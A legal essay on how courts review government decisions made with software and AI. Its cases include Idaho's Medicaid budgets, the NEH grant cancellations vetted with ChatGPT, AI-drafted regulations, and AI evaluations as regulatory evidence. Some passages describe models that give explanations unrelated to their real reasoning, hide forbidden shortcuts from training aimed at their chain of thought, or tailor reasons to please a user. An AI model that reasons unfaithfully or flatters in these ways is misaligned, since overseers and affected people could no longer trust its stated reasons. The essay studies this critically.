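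In the Fifth Circuit's decision, Judge James Ho set out the main arguments for the government's side, although he followed precedent and voted to cancel the rules. The Act directs courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, which may mean only that a judge should disregard the rule in the case at hand. Another section of the Act lists remedies but does not include cancellation. Cancellation also lets a single successful challenge defeat a rule everywhere, so the government has to win every case to keep it. However, courts have cancelled rules under the Act for decades, and Kavanaugh wrote in 2024 that the Act authorises them to do so.

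Courts would find it hard to limit relief to the parties for many rules based on models. Public Citizen challenged the truck drivers' 11-hour limit to protect people who share the road with tired drivers. A court could not have protected Public Citizen's members without changing the limit for every truck they might meet. A ruling for the government might also leave many of EPA's air pollution rules unaffected, because the Clean Air Act has its own review provision, which lets a court "reverse" an unlawful rule.

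## When software decides about particular people and organisations

The truck drivers' 11-hour limit applied to every long-haul driver in the country. Governments also use models to decide individual cases, such as how much a state will spend next year on one disabled woman's care. Commenting on the equations in advance would do little to help her. She needs to know the model's assumptions about her, and she needs someone who can correct them.

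In the United States these rights come mainly from the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law. Courts count a benefit that someone is legally entitled to as property. The rule also binds state departments and school districts, which the federal Administrative Procedure Act does not cover. To decide how much procedure a person is due, judges use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh

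- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely a mistake is, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk; and
- what the safeguard would cost the government.

### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for the care of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. A computer program sets a yearly limit on each person's spending. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes how it works:

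1. An assessor visits, talks to a guardian or relative, and fills in a six-page form about the person's needs.
2. The assessor types the answers into a computer.
3. The program begins with a starting sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer.
4. The person draws up a plan for care that fits within the total.

One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

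Anyone with the list of amounts could check this by hand, but the state would not release its method. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, the department called its methods "secrets" and had cut some budgets by up to 42 per cent. In a later settlement, the state agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy the methods.

Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected three versions of the letter that told people their new budgets. One version, he wrote, "does not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget", according to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld his order against the cuts, and Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) notes that the Medicaid Act requires such letters to give reasons. The third version let an assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a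 change. If she had relied on somebody else's remark, the person would not learn what the remark was. Winmill suggested separate boxes, with a space to explain any change the assessor had not seen for herself.

These rulings require a more individual explanation than the one EPA had to give when it defended its growth forecasting method to everyone. Idaho had to tell each person which facts about her had changed.

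### A tool that nobody tested

The state built the program from records of what participants had needed and spent in earlier years, but most of those records turned out to be useless.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| At the start | 3,512 |
| After removing plainly wrong ones | about 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Used to build the tool | 733 |

One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. Many others had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems. The state lost 79 per cent of the full 3,512 records. Winmill wrote that it had lost 66 per cent of its original sample, but that is roughly the share lost from the 2,200 records.

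The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. Winmill replied that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. He could have made the stronger objection that the records did not drop out at random. A random sample of 733 would have been large enough, but the state's own analyst found that bad record-keeping had left one region substantially underrepresented. If care cost more there than elsewhere, the tool would have set budgets too low, and a larger sample with the same gap would not have helped.

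The state's staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. The state answered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Both can be true. If nine people each get $2,000 more than they need and a tenth person gets $10,000 too little, the average budget is $800 more than needed, but the tenth person still goes without some of the care they need.

The state once let people ask staff to reconsider their budgets, and staff raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. This figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because people with a good case were probably more likely to ask, but it was a clear reason to test the tool. The state abolished this kind of review instead. It never counted how many people got too little, and it did not update the tool every year, although it knew it should. A manager testified that the department had planned regular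 tests but stopped on legal advice once it was sued.

Winmill held that taking away people's benefits on the basis of a tool this unreliable is arbitrary and so violates due process. The two sides' experts disagreed, so he did not say how to repair the tool. He told the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve it and test it regularly, and added that he was not asking for perfection.

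### Appealing against a number

Because the tool would be wrong for hundreds of people, Winmill looked closely at how they could appeal. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase. The manager used her own judgment, and people whose requests she refused did not learn why. A hearing officer could send the case back to her colleagues but could not change the budget.

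Most participants could not have managed an appeal alone, and almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian. The department did not pay anyone specifically to help participants appeal. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people without family or a willing volunteer could appeal, the manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Many budgets also depended on a test of everyday skills, such as copying a circle or asking for food. The assessor added up the scores from about 17 pages of a booklet and copied them onto worksheets by hand. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and their answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The test's publisher said that copying would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers.

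The judge applied the *Mathews* test to the booklet. The stakes were high, and nobody can prove a mistake in a document that the hearing officer may not see. The state could protect the publisher's interests without a complete ban on disclosure, by releasing only the scoring pages under a confidentiality order. Professor Kanis would have accepted a similar arrangement for his fracture equations in *Servier*.

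Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce plans for using the booklet on appeal, defining "health and safety", and finding every participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. Providing helpers is expensive, but someone who can't read the letter can make little use of a right to contest the decision without help.

### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, in deciding which teachers to dismiss. SAS scored teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with the results its software predicted. It treated the software as a trade secret, and even the district could not check it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas held that teachers could take their due-process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were correct.

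The district relied on whatever the company sent. Correcting one score was also difficult because each teacher's score depended on the others', so recalculating one might have changed everyone's result. The banks' levies in the German bank's case depended on each other in much the same way.

The court did not order SAS to publish its code. It reasoned that if a public body can't give teachers a fair hearing without revealing a company's secrets, the remedy is to stop using the scores for dismissals rather than to disclose the secrets. A company may therefore keep its code private, but an agency may then be unable to use the product to decide whether to dismiss people.

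The teachers lost their claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all. A policy needs very little rationality to be constitutional, so a crude measure of teaching can pass. The two sides settled later that year, so no trial decided whether the scores were accurate. The Idaho ruling went further because Winmill had evidence about how the state built its tool, and he held that the tool itself was unlawful.

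### Checking facial recognition for bias

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal considered a police camera system that scanned crowds in Cardiff and compared each face with a watchlist. Nobody had shown the system to be faulty. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected that the cameras had probably scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest.

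He won on three grounds. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and the force's assessment of the effects on privacy was inadequate. The force had also broken its duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider whether its policies might discriminate, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities.

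A system can be accurate overall and still be biased. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women walk past a camera, none of them on the list, and the system wrongly matches 5 men and 20 women. It is right about almost 99.9 per cent of people, but a woman is four times as likely as a man to be wrongly matched. To calculate the real rates, the police would have needed to know how many men and women passed without a match, but the system deleted those faces almost immediately. This protected people's privacy but made the software harder to test for bias.

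The manufacturer would not disclose the photographs it had used to train the software. The court understood the commercial reason but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty. The police also said that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people misidentify faces too. An officer's check may prevent a wrongful stop, but it does not establish whether the software repeatedly misidentifies women.

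The Idaho plaintiffs had evidence of errors, whereas Bridges won without proving any. The equality duty is therefore closer to a general requirement to validate software than anything in the American cases about models. But it covers only discrimination, so software that misidentifies all groups at the same rate could satisfy it.

### What a scored person must be told

EU data-protection law gives people rights against companies as well as public bodies. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

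The company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually used to turn her data into her score. Sending her the algorithm or a long technical account of every step is not enough. Showing how much different data about her would have changed the result may be enough. For an Idaho care budget, an explanation that a person could dispute without knowing any statistics might be: "The assessor recorded that you can eat without help. If you had needed help, your budget would have been $2,000 higher."

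A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule. This procedure is more flexible than the remedy in Houston, but it depends on an official who can understand what the company hands over.

An explanation of one result would help a woman in Idaho correct a wrong answer on her form, but it would not tell her that the state had built the tool from a fifth of its records. Finding that out took lawyers, statisticians and four years of litigation. The fullest rights also apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may argue that they do not apply because an employee approved the result.

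### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million from the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds research and public projects in subjects such as history and literature. Scholarly societies, authors and grant holders sued. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

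President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the Endowment's staff rated grants awarded under his predecessor for their connection to DEI. Two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. DOGE was a cost-cutting office that Trump had created by executive order. Neither man had experience in government or in awarding grants. They read the short descriptions in a spreadsheet but none of the applications.

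Fox gave ChatGPT the description of each grant that the staff had rated as unconnected with DEI and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes | The industry influenced officials and affected waste management |
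| Digitising medical books with liftable flaps | It fills a gap in digitisation and so promotes "inclusivity" |
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | It preserves "underrepresented voices" |

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had produced reasons to suit its user. That is possible, but the wording of the question could by itself explain many of the answers. Almost any project about people relates to diversity "at all", and without a definition nobody could say which answers were wrong. Nobody first tested the question on grants that staff had already classified carefully. The closest thing to a test came in the lawsuit, when lawyers showed some of the results to Michael McDonald, who had been the Endowment's acting chair. He said that neither the newspapers nor the flap books involved DEI.

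### Who decided

By law, the Endowment's chair awards its grants, with advice from a council of 26 private citizens. Nobody told McDonald that the reasons on the final list came from ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not consider AI suitable for the job. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects where the stated reason for termination showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox sent the termination letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

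The government argued that McDonald had made the decision and DOGE had only advised him. McMahon found that DOGE had decided, and that Congress had given it no power over these grants. The government had hurt its position by telling the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory.

*Costle* required the agency to keep responsibility for a decision instead of leaving it to the computer. Here the agency had lost that responsibility to two men from another office, who used ChatGPT as one of several tools. The ruling therefore does not settle how heavily an official can rely on software before the software has in effect made the decision. It does show that an official's signature is weak evidence that the official made the decision. McDonald could not explain why some grants survived and others did not, and McMahon took that as evidence that he had not made the choices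 himself.

### How the prompt came to light

The letters to grant holders mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. One version said the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that the Endowment was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. A recipient could not have learned from this how the government had chosen her project.

She would not have learned this from the administrative record either. The government first produced 27 documents, all from the Endowment, and none showed who had chosen the grants or how. In December 2025 the court held that this was not the whole record. It ordered the government to produce DOGE's material too, including a shared spreadsheet central to the review, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government then released about 3,700 more documents,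 including a spreadsheet that contained the prompt, and Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had to answer questions under oath.

This evidence changed the result. In July 2025, before she had it, McMahon thought the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on DOGE's authority. A court that considered only the original 27 documents might never have learned of ChatGPT's role.

Some evidence may be gone. McDonald testified that he had set messages on the app Signal to delete themselves within days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for this. An agency that uses a chatbot could lose its prompts just as easily, and without the prompts in this case, nobody could have shown that Fox never defined DEI.

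### What the ruling leaves open

The judge cancelled the terminations on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by penalising grant holders for viewpoints the government disliked.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using characteristics such as race, sex and religion to select grants.
- DOGE had no statutory authority to make them.

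Judge McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' further claim that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, though some press accounts say she ruled that they were. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that some Administrative Procedure Act challenges to grant cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. McMahon chose to wait for a full decision from the justices because the plaintiffs had already won all the relief she could grant.

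No court in this case has therefore decided whether an official with proper authority may rely on a chatbot's one-line answers. The plastics answer would be hard to defend under *State Farm*, because nothing in it connects the project with diversity. An agency that defined its terms, tested the prompt and had staff read the applications would have a much better case on that point. But it could still lose on the other grounds, because punishing a viewpoint is unlawful however careful the method, and McMahon read the Endowment's statute as barring mass cancellations for a change of ideology, whoever orders them.

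The court ordered the government to withdraw the terminations and not to give the money to anyone else. It did not order payment, and grant holders may have to sue separately to get it. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the case was still open in late August. The scholarly societies have separately appealed to the same court over the Endowment's closed offices and programmes, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

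## What would make decisions by and about AI reviewable

Judge McMahon decided the humanities grants case without ruling on whether an official with proper authority may rely on a chatbot. Other judges will probably face that question soon, because federal agencies now use AI to draft rules and sort public comments on them. Courts may also have to review decisions about AI itself, because regulators can now restrict or fine the companies that develop it. Much of the regulators' evidence will come from AI evaluations, which are tests that estimate what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave.

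### Rules drafted with Gemini

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could write regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, had told colleagues "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. It also reported that he wanted a complete draft of a rule within 30 days of the first idea, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write it.

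The presenter in December said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. But one employee recalled that the sample notice the presenter generated seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. Another said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

Other agencies use AI for narrower tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses it to label each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, describes two other tools. EPA is developing one to sort comments, and the Treasury has reported one that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the repeal documents. A DOGE associate built a similar deregulation tool, SweetREX, and pitched it to the housing department. Public Citizen, which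 opposes such uses, could not establish whether the department used it.

Former federal officials warned in August 2026 that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI will make decisions harder to explain and defend.

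According to the law professor Bridget Dooling, opponents of a rule may not know that they have anything to challenge, because agencies don't say which rules AI helped to write and readers often can't tell from the text. Courts also presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Dooling argues that AI destroys the assumption that agencies control the writing of their own rules.

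If a rule drafted by Gemini ignores a serious objection, opponents can win under *State Farm* without learning that Gemini wrote it. The harder case is a rule with good published reasons that no official considered. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, expects AI to give agencies better-looking justifications, but not necessarily better decisions, unless their incentives change. A chatbot could have taken seconds to write an explanation of the trucking agency's data point at hour 17, whether or not that explanation was the agency's real reason.

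### Is existing law enough?

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, summarises an argument by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr. An agency that uses machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data for itself, may be unable to explain a particular output. But it can explain how it designed the system, what data it used and how well the system did in tests. Coglianese and Lehr think this should satisfy a court, because judges have never had to "peer into the minds of government administrators" either. They add that judges defer most on technical questions.

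The note agrees that agencies could often satisfy the letter of the law in this way but doubts that the result would always be rational or transparent. It tests the argument on three invented rules.

| Agency | What the software finds | How the agency could defend the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Companies that lend securities for short periods are more likely to break the rules | Its own enforcement records show the same pattern |
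| FDA | Drugs with a certain combination of three features are likely to harm children | The software has predicted well before, but nobody knows why these features matter |
| Social Security Administration | Which disability claims will almost certainly succeed or fail | In such clear cases, the software is as accurate as officials |

The first rule raises no new legal problem, because the Commission can defend it without mentioning the software. The FDA's rule rests entirely on the software's record, and sensibly designed software can still produce bad results. Amazon spent years developing a program to rank job applicants. The program learned from mostly male CVs and marked down any that contained the word "women's". Engineers removed the bias they found but could not be sure there were no others, so Amazon abandoned the program. An error in the FDA's predictions would be harder to notice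 than the bias Amazon found.

The same note challenges the claim that judges should defer to agencies on machine learning because it is technical. The FDA's staff are experts on drugs, not on software design. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court deferred because nobody could know whether buried waste would leak. But if an agency uses AI to find the date of a claimant's last medical appointment, a clerk can look up the answer, even though the tool is complicated.

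Other critics object more fundamentally. Eden Sarid and Omri Ben-Zvi, whom the note cites, argue that facts about a system's design do not supply the reasons for a specific decision. Arvind Salem makes a related argument in *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026). An agency may not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, and he argues that an agency using AI can't tell whether it has. Commercial models learn partly from social media, including racist posts, and the vendor's licence may keep the training data secret. Salem accepts that officials also hide their real motives, and that courts respond by checking that they followed proper procedure. But he thinks courts tolerate this only because government needs human officials, and it does not need AI.

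Salem's argument is too broad if it counts against every use of a model trained on offensive material. The Commission's rule on securities lending would be just as well supported if the software had been trained on the worst material on the internet, because the enforcement records support the rule independently.

Coglianese and Lehr's comparison with officials' minds has a different weakness. Courts rarely ask what an official was thinking, but they require reasons that the evidence supports. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for a census question because it appeared contrived. The cases on fit raise another problem, which neither side of this debate stresses. Suppose a manufacturer shows that its drug has all three suspicious features but has not harmed children in trials. If the FDA can reply only that its software is usually right, its position is much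 like EPA's when EPA said it "still believes" its gas model suited a solid. The FDA would probably lose, at least for that drug.

*Machine Rulemaking* proposes that agencies report every year on their software's error rates and odd results, and that people be able to challenge its continued use. Both measures would suit software that changes after the agency adopts it. Under existing law, a critic can petition the agency to repeal the rule and sue if it refuses, but courts review such refusals very deferentially.

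### What to disclose and what to test

Ascher suggests in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that US agencies' existing duties to disclose data and explain models extend to AI. His organisation, Governing for Impact, asked the government's personnel agency whether it had used AI for a proposed rule on civil servants. If so, it asked for the product, the training data, the prompts, the outputs, and how staff had used and checked them.

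Ascher concedes that the duty may not cover every use. An agency probably need not mention that it asked Gemini to shorten a paragraph, but it probably should mention that it asked Gemini which health studies to rely on. Executive Order 14303 could require an agency to publish source code in some cases, but an agency that rents access to a commercial model doesn't have the code.

A chatbot also needs a fuller description than a set of equations. EPA's power-station model gave the same answer whenever anyone ran it with the same inputs. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its developer may replace it between them. To let outsiders reconstruct what happened, an agency would have to keep

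- the exact version of the model and the dates of use;
- every prompt, including standing instructions that users don't normally see;
- the settings, such as how much randomness the model uses;
- the documents it gave the model; and
- all the outputs, including those it threw away.

These records would give critics much of what the Dutch ministers had to publish about AERIUS. But critics would still lack a copy they could run with their own assumptions, which Eisai got. To let them run the model that way, the agency would need a contract that keeps the old version available until any lawsuit is over.

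An agency has to validate a model on the task it gives the model. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 50 raise significant objections that it must answer. A tool that marks every comment as insignificant is right 99.5 per cent of the time and misses all 50. Labels like the CDC's don't solve this, because the duty to respond depends on the objection, not on whether the writer supports the rule. A supporter may still point out a mistake in the rule's cost model.

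Checking a sample of the comments that the tool sets aside can leave many significant ones undetected. If staff read 300 at random and find none that are significant, they can be 95 per cent confident only that significant comments make up less than about 1 per cent of those set aside. If the tool set aside nearly 10,000, it could still have missed almost 100 significant comments. A better test is to give the tool comments that staff already know to be significant and count how many it finds. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* suggests doing this with past rulemakings, where the agency has its own analysis for comparison. It also advises agencies not to use AI when checking the output would take as much work as doing the task.

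### When the stated reason is not the real one

If an agency tries to meet the demand for an explanation by asking the model for one, the model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. The same is true of the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

Salem points out that when a user asks a model to explain itself, nothing guarantees that the reason it gives is the one that produced its output. Training can make a mismatch more likely. If a developer penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may stop mentioning a forbidden shortcut but still use it.

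Anthropic, a leading developer, has accidentally trained a model against its own written reasoning, known as its chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected about 8 per cent of training episodes for the model Claude Mythos Preview. The accident doesn't prove that the model's reasoning became misleading. But an agency that licenses a model would not know about such an accident unless the developer disclosed it.

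The problem matters less when an official can check the reasons herself. If Gemini recommends a stricter pipeline standard because of three accident studies, she can read the studies, conclude that they support the standard, and adopt that reasoning before the agency decides, just as she could with a junior colleague's memo. The *Chenery* rule requires the agency to have given the reason when it made the decision, but the agency doesn't need to have thought of it unaided.

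She can't do this when the model's output is itself the evidence, as with the FDA's invented rule or a score that ranks benefit claims. In those cases, experiments on the model are more trustworthy than the explanation it generates. Staff can change one fact, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the EU Court of Justice accepted that this kind of information may be enough of an explanation for a person who has been given a credit score. The information is still incomplete, because two facts may matter only in combination, and nobody can test every combination.

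### Who can restrict an AI developer?

When an authority acts against an AI company, the available lawsuits depend heavily on the statute.

| Law | What the authority can do | How the dispute reaches a court |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2026, the European Commission can test general-purpose models, restrict or recall them, and fine a developer 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer challenges the decision in the EU's General Court |
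| California's SB 53 | The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents or tell the truth about catastrophic risks | The attorney general sues the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of similar duties | The attorney general sues the developer |

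Neither state law lets officials take a model off the market because it did badly in a test. A test result could still matter in California, for instance if the attorney general claims that a company misrepresented it. But the attorney general would have to prove the violation, and the court would hear evidence and find the facts itself. The rules about deferring to an agency's record would therefore have little effect.

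The EU courts are therefore the most likely to hear a challenge to a restriction based on an AI evaluation. The AI Act lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The *UPS* ruling, which gave a merging company the right to comment on the final version of an econometric model, very probably applies to AI evaluations too, though no EU court has yet said so.

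Outsiders are less able to go to court. A person who thinks the Commission has been too lenient would normally have to show that its decision concerned them directly and individually, which is hard when everyone shares the risk. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties. Most complaints that reach the courts will therefore be that a regulator did too much, so judges will seldom review evidence that it was too lenient.

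### Redacted evidence

Developers hold much of the best evidence about their own systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on one index of ability, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

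The public can't check the broader conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

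If a regulator restricted Anthropic on the basis of this assessment, the redactions would do little to hamper the company's defence, because it already knows what was redacted, but they would hamper a competitor or campaign group that thought the regulator had misread the evidence. In the radio case, the court did not let the FCC rely on a study while hiding the inconvenient parts, but the FCC had not claimed that they contained trade secrets. METR's table would at least help a challenger show what was missing, as the visible headings did for the radio operators. A court could also follow the German bank's case and ask whether the regulator could release more without exposing the secrets.

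The regulator itself would need the full version, because a public version can leave out how close a judgment was. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's evaluators, who saw the private version, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

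Evidence can still be weak when reviewers have access to it. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the company's model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and framing of its questions. A lawyer could raise the same objections to a regulator's evaluation.

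### Sixty-one passes in 100 trials

Suppose Congress bans the sale of any AI system that can complete more than 50 per cent of a class of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into company networks. No current law sets a limit like this. A federal regulator runs 100 trials of a system, which succeeds in 61 of them. The regulator restricts the system's sale, and the developer sues.

The 95 per cent interval for the pass rate runs from about 51 to 70 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 50 per cent, the chance of 61 or more passes would be less than 2 per cent. This is respectable evidence, but the calculation holds only if the trials were independent and graded correctly. If two of the 61 passes were really failures, the lower end of the interval would fall to 49 per cent.

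**Disclosure.** The developer wants to see the tasks, the transcripts and the grades. The regulator issued an order against one company rather than a general rule, so notice-and-comment duties don't apply. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on informal decisions don't create a general duty to show a company the evidence. But the Constitution may require it. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms.

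The regulator has reasons to resist publishing the tasks and transcripts. The developer could train its next system on the tasks, and readers might learn from the transcripts how to break into networks. The regulator could instead show everything to a few named experts under a secrecy order, and use new tasks next time.

**Explanation.** The developer repeats the test and reports 48 passes. Chance alone would produce a gap of 13 or more about once in 15 such pairs of tests, so the regulator can't safely dismiss the result as luck. The two sides may have given the system different tools or a different number of attempts. The regulator has to find the difference and explain why its own set-up is right.

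**Fit.** The 100 trials may not be 100 separate tasks. Suppose the regulator tried each of ten tasks ten times, and the system nearly always passed six and nearly always failed the other four. The repeats add little evidence about dangerous tasks in general, so the result is closer to six passes in ten than to 61 in 100. The interval for six in ten runs from about 31 to 83 per cent.

Which version of the system the regulator tested also matters. A test with the safeguards switched off shows what the system can do, but not what an ordinary customer can make it do. The statute determines which of these counts. A regulator concerned with what customers can do would need evidence that they can get around the safeguards.

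Under a fixed limit of 50 per cent, the regulator does not need to compare the system with others. But if the law applied only to a system that significantly adds to the danger, the regulator would need a baseline for comparison. Suppose a rival product that anyone can download passes 58 of the same 100 trials. The restricted system's estimated pass rate is three percentage points higher, with an interval from about 11 points lower to 17 points higher. The regulator could not tell from these results whether the restricted system was any more dangerous than the rival.

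**Uncertainty.** A 95 per cent interval is a statistical convention, not a legal standard. If the legal test is only whether the system more likely than not exceeds the limit, even 55 passes might be enough. If the law requires clear and convincing evidence, as the boiler statute does, 61 may be too few. If it requires a margin of safety, the regulator might be able to act on 45.

The regulator must also report the tests that gave different results. If the true pass rate is 50 per cent and the regulator runs 20 separate sets of 100 trials, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one set will score 61 or more. If the regulator published only the highest score, a court could not tell from it that the other sets had been run.

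**A human decision-maker.** The regulator may use another AI system to grade the transcripts, but its staff should grade a sample themselves and record how often they disagree with it. An official with legal authority must also weigh the evidence and decide on the restriction, not just sign the order.

### The record the regulator would need

The regulator should collect most of this evidence while it runs the test, because the developer may withdraw the version it tested before a court hears the case. "Settled" in the table refers to the general duty, but no court has yet applied these duties to a restriction like this one.

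| Demand | What to put in the record | Settled law or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given at the time | A dated decision explaining why 61 passes break the limit | Settled in the US by *Chenery* |
| Disclosure | Tasks, transcripts, grades, version, prompts and settings, with secure access to dangerous material | Settled for econometric models in EU merger cases; an inference for AI evaluations, in the US from *Ralls* |
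| Answers to critics | A reply to the developer's 48 passes, ideally with new trials under both set-ups | Settled that serious objections need a reasoned answer; new trials are an inference |
| Fit | Evidence that the tasks and the tested version match what the statute covers | Settled that the test needs a rational link to reality; how much evidence is an inference |
| Validation | The number of distinct tasks, and a second grading of a sample | Mostly an inference, since US courts don't require validation in every case |
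| Comparison | Results for other available systems | Needed only if the statute asks about added danger |
| Uncertainty | The interval, the method behind it and every test run | Settled that the agency must address important uncertainties; the specific list is an inference |
| Human decision | Notes showing that an authorised official weighed the evidence | Settled that the official needs authority; how far she may rely on software is open |

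If the regulator loses because it failed to explain the developer's 48 passes, the court could send the decision back without lifting the restriction. Under the D.C. Circuit's usual test, the danger of releasing the system would favour keeping the restriction in force. But the developer could lose most of the product's commercial life while the regulator repeats its tests, so a court that keeps the restriction would have good reason to set the regulator a deadline.
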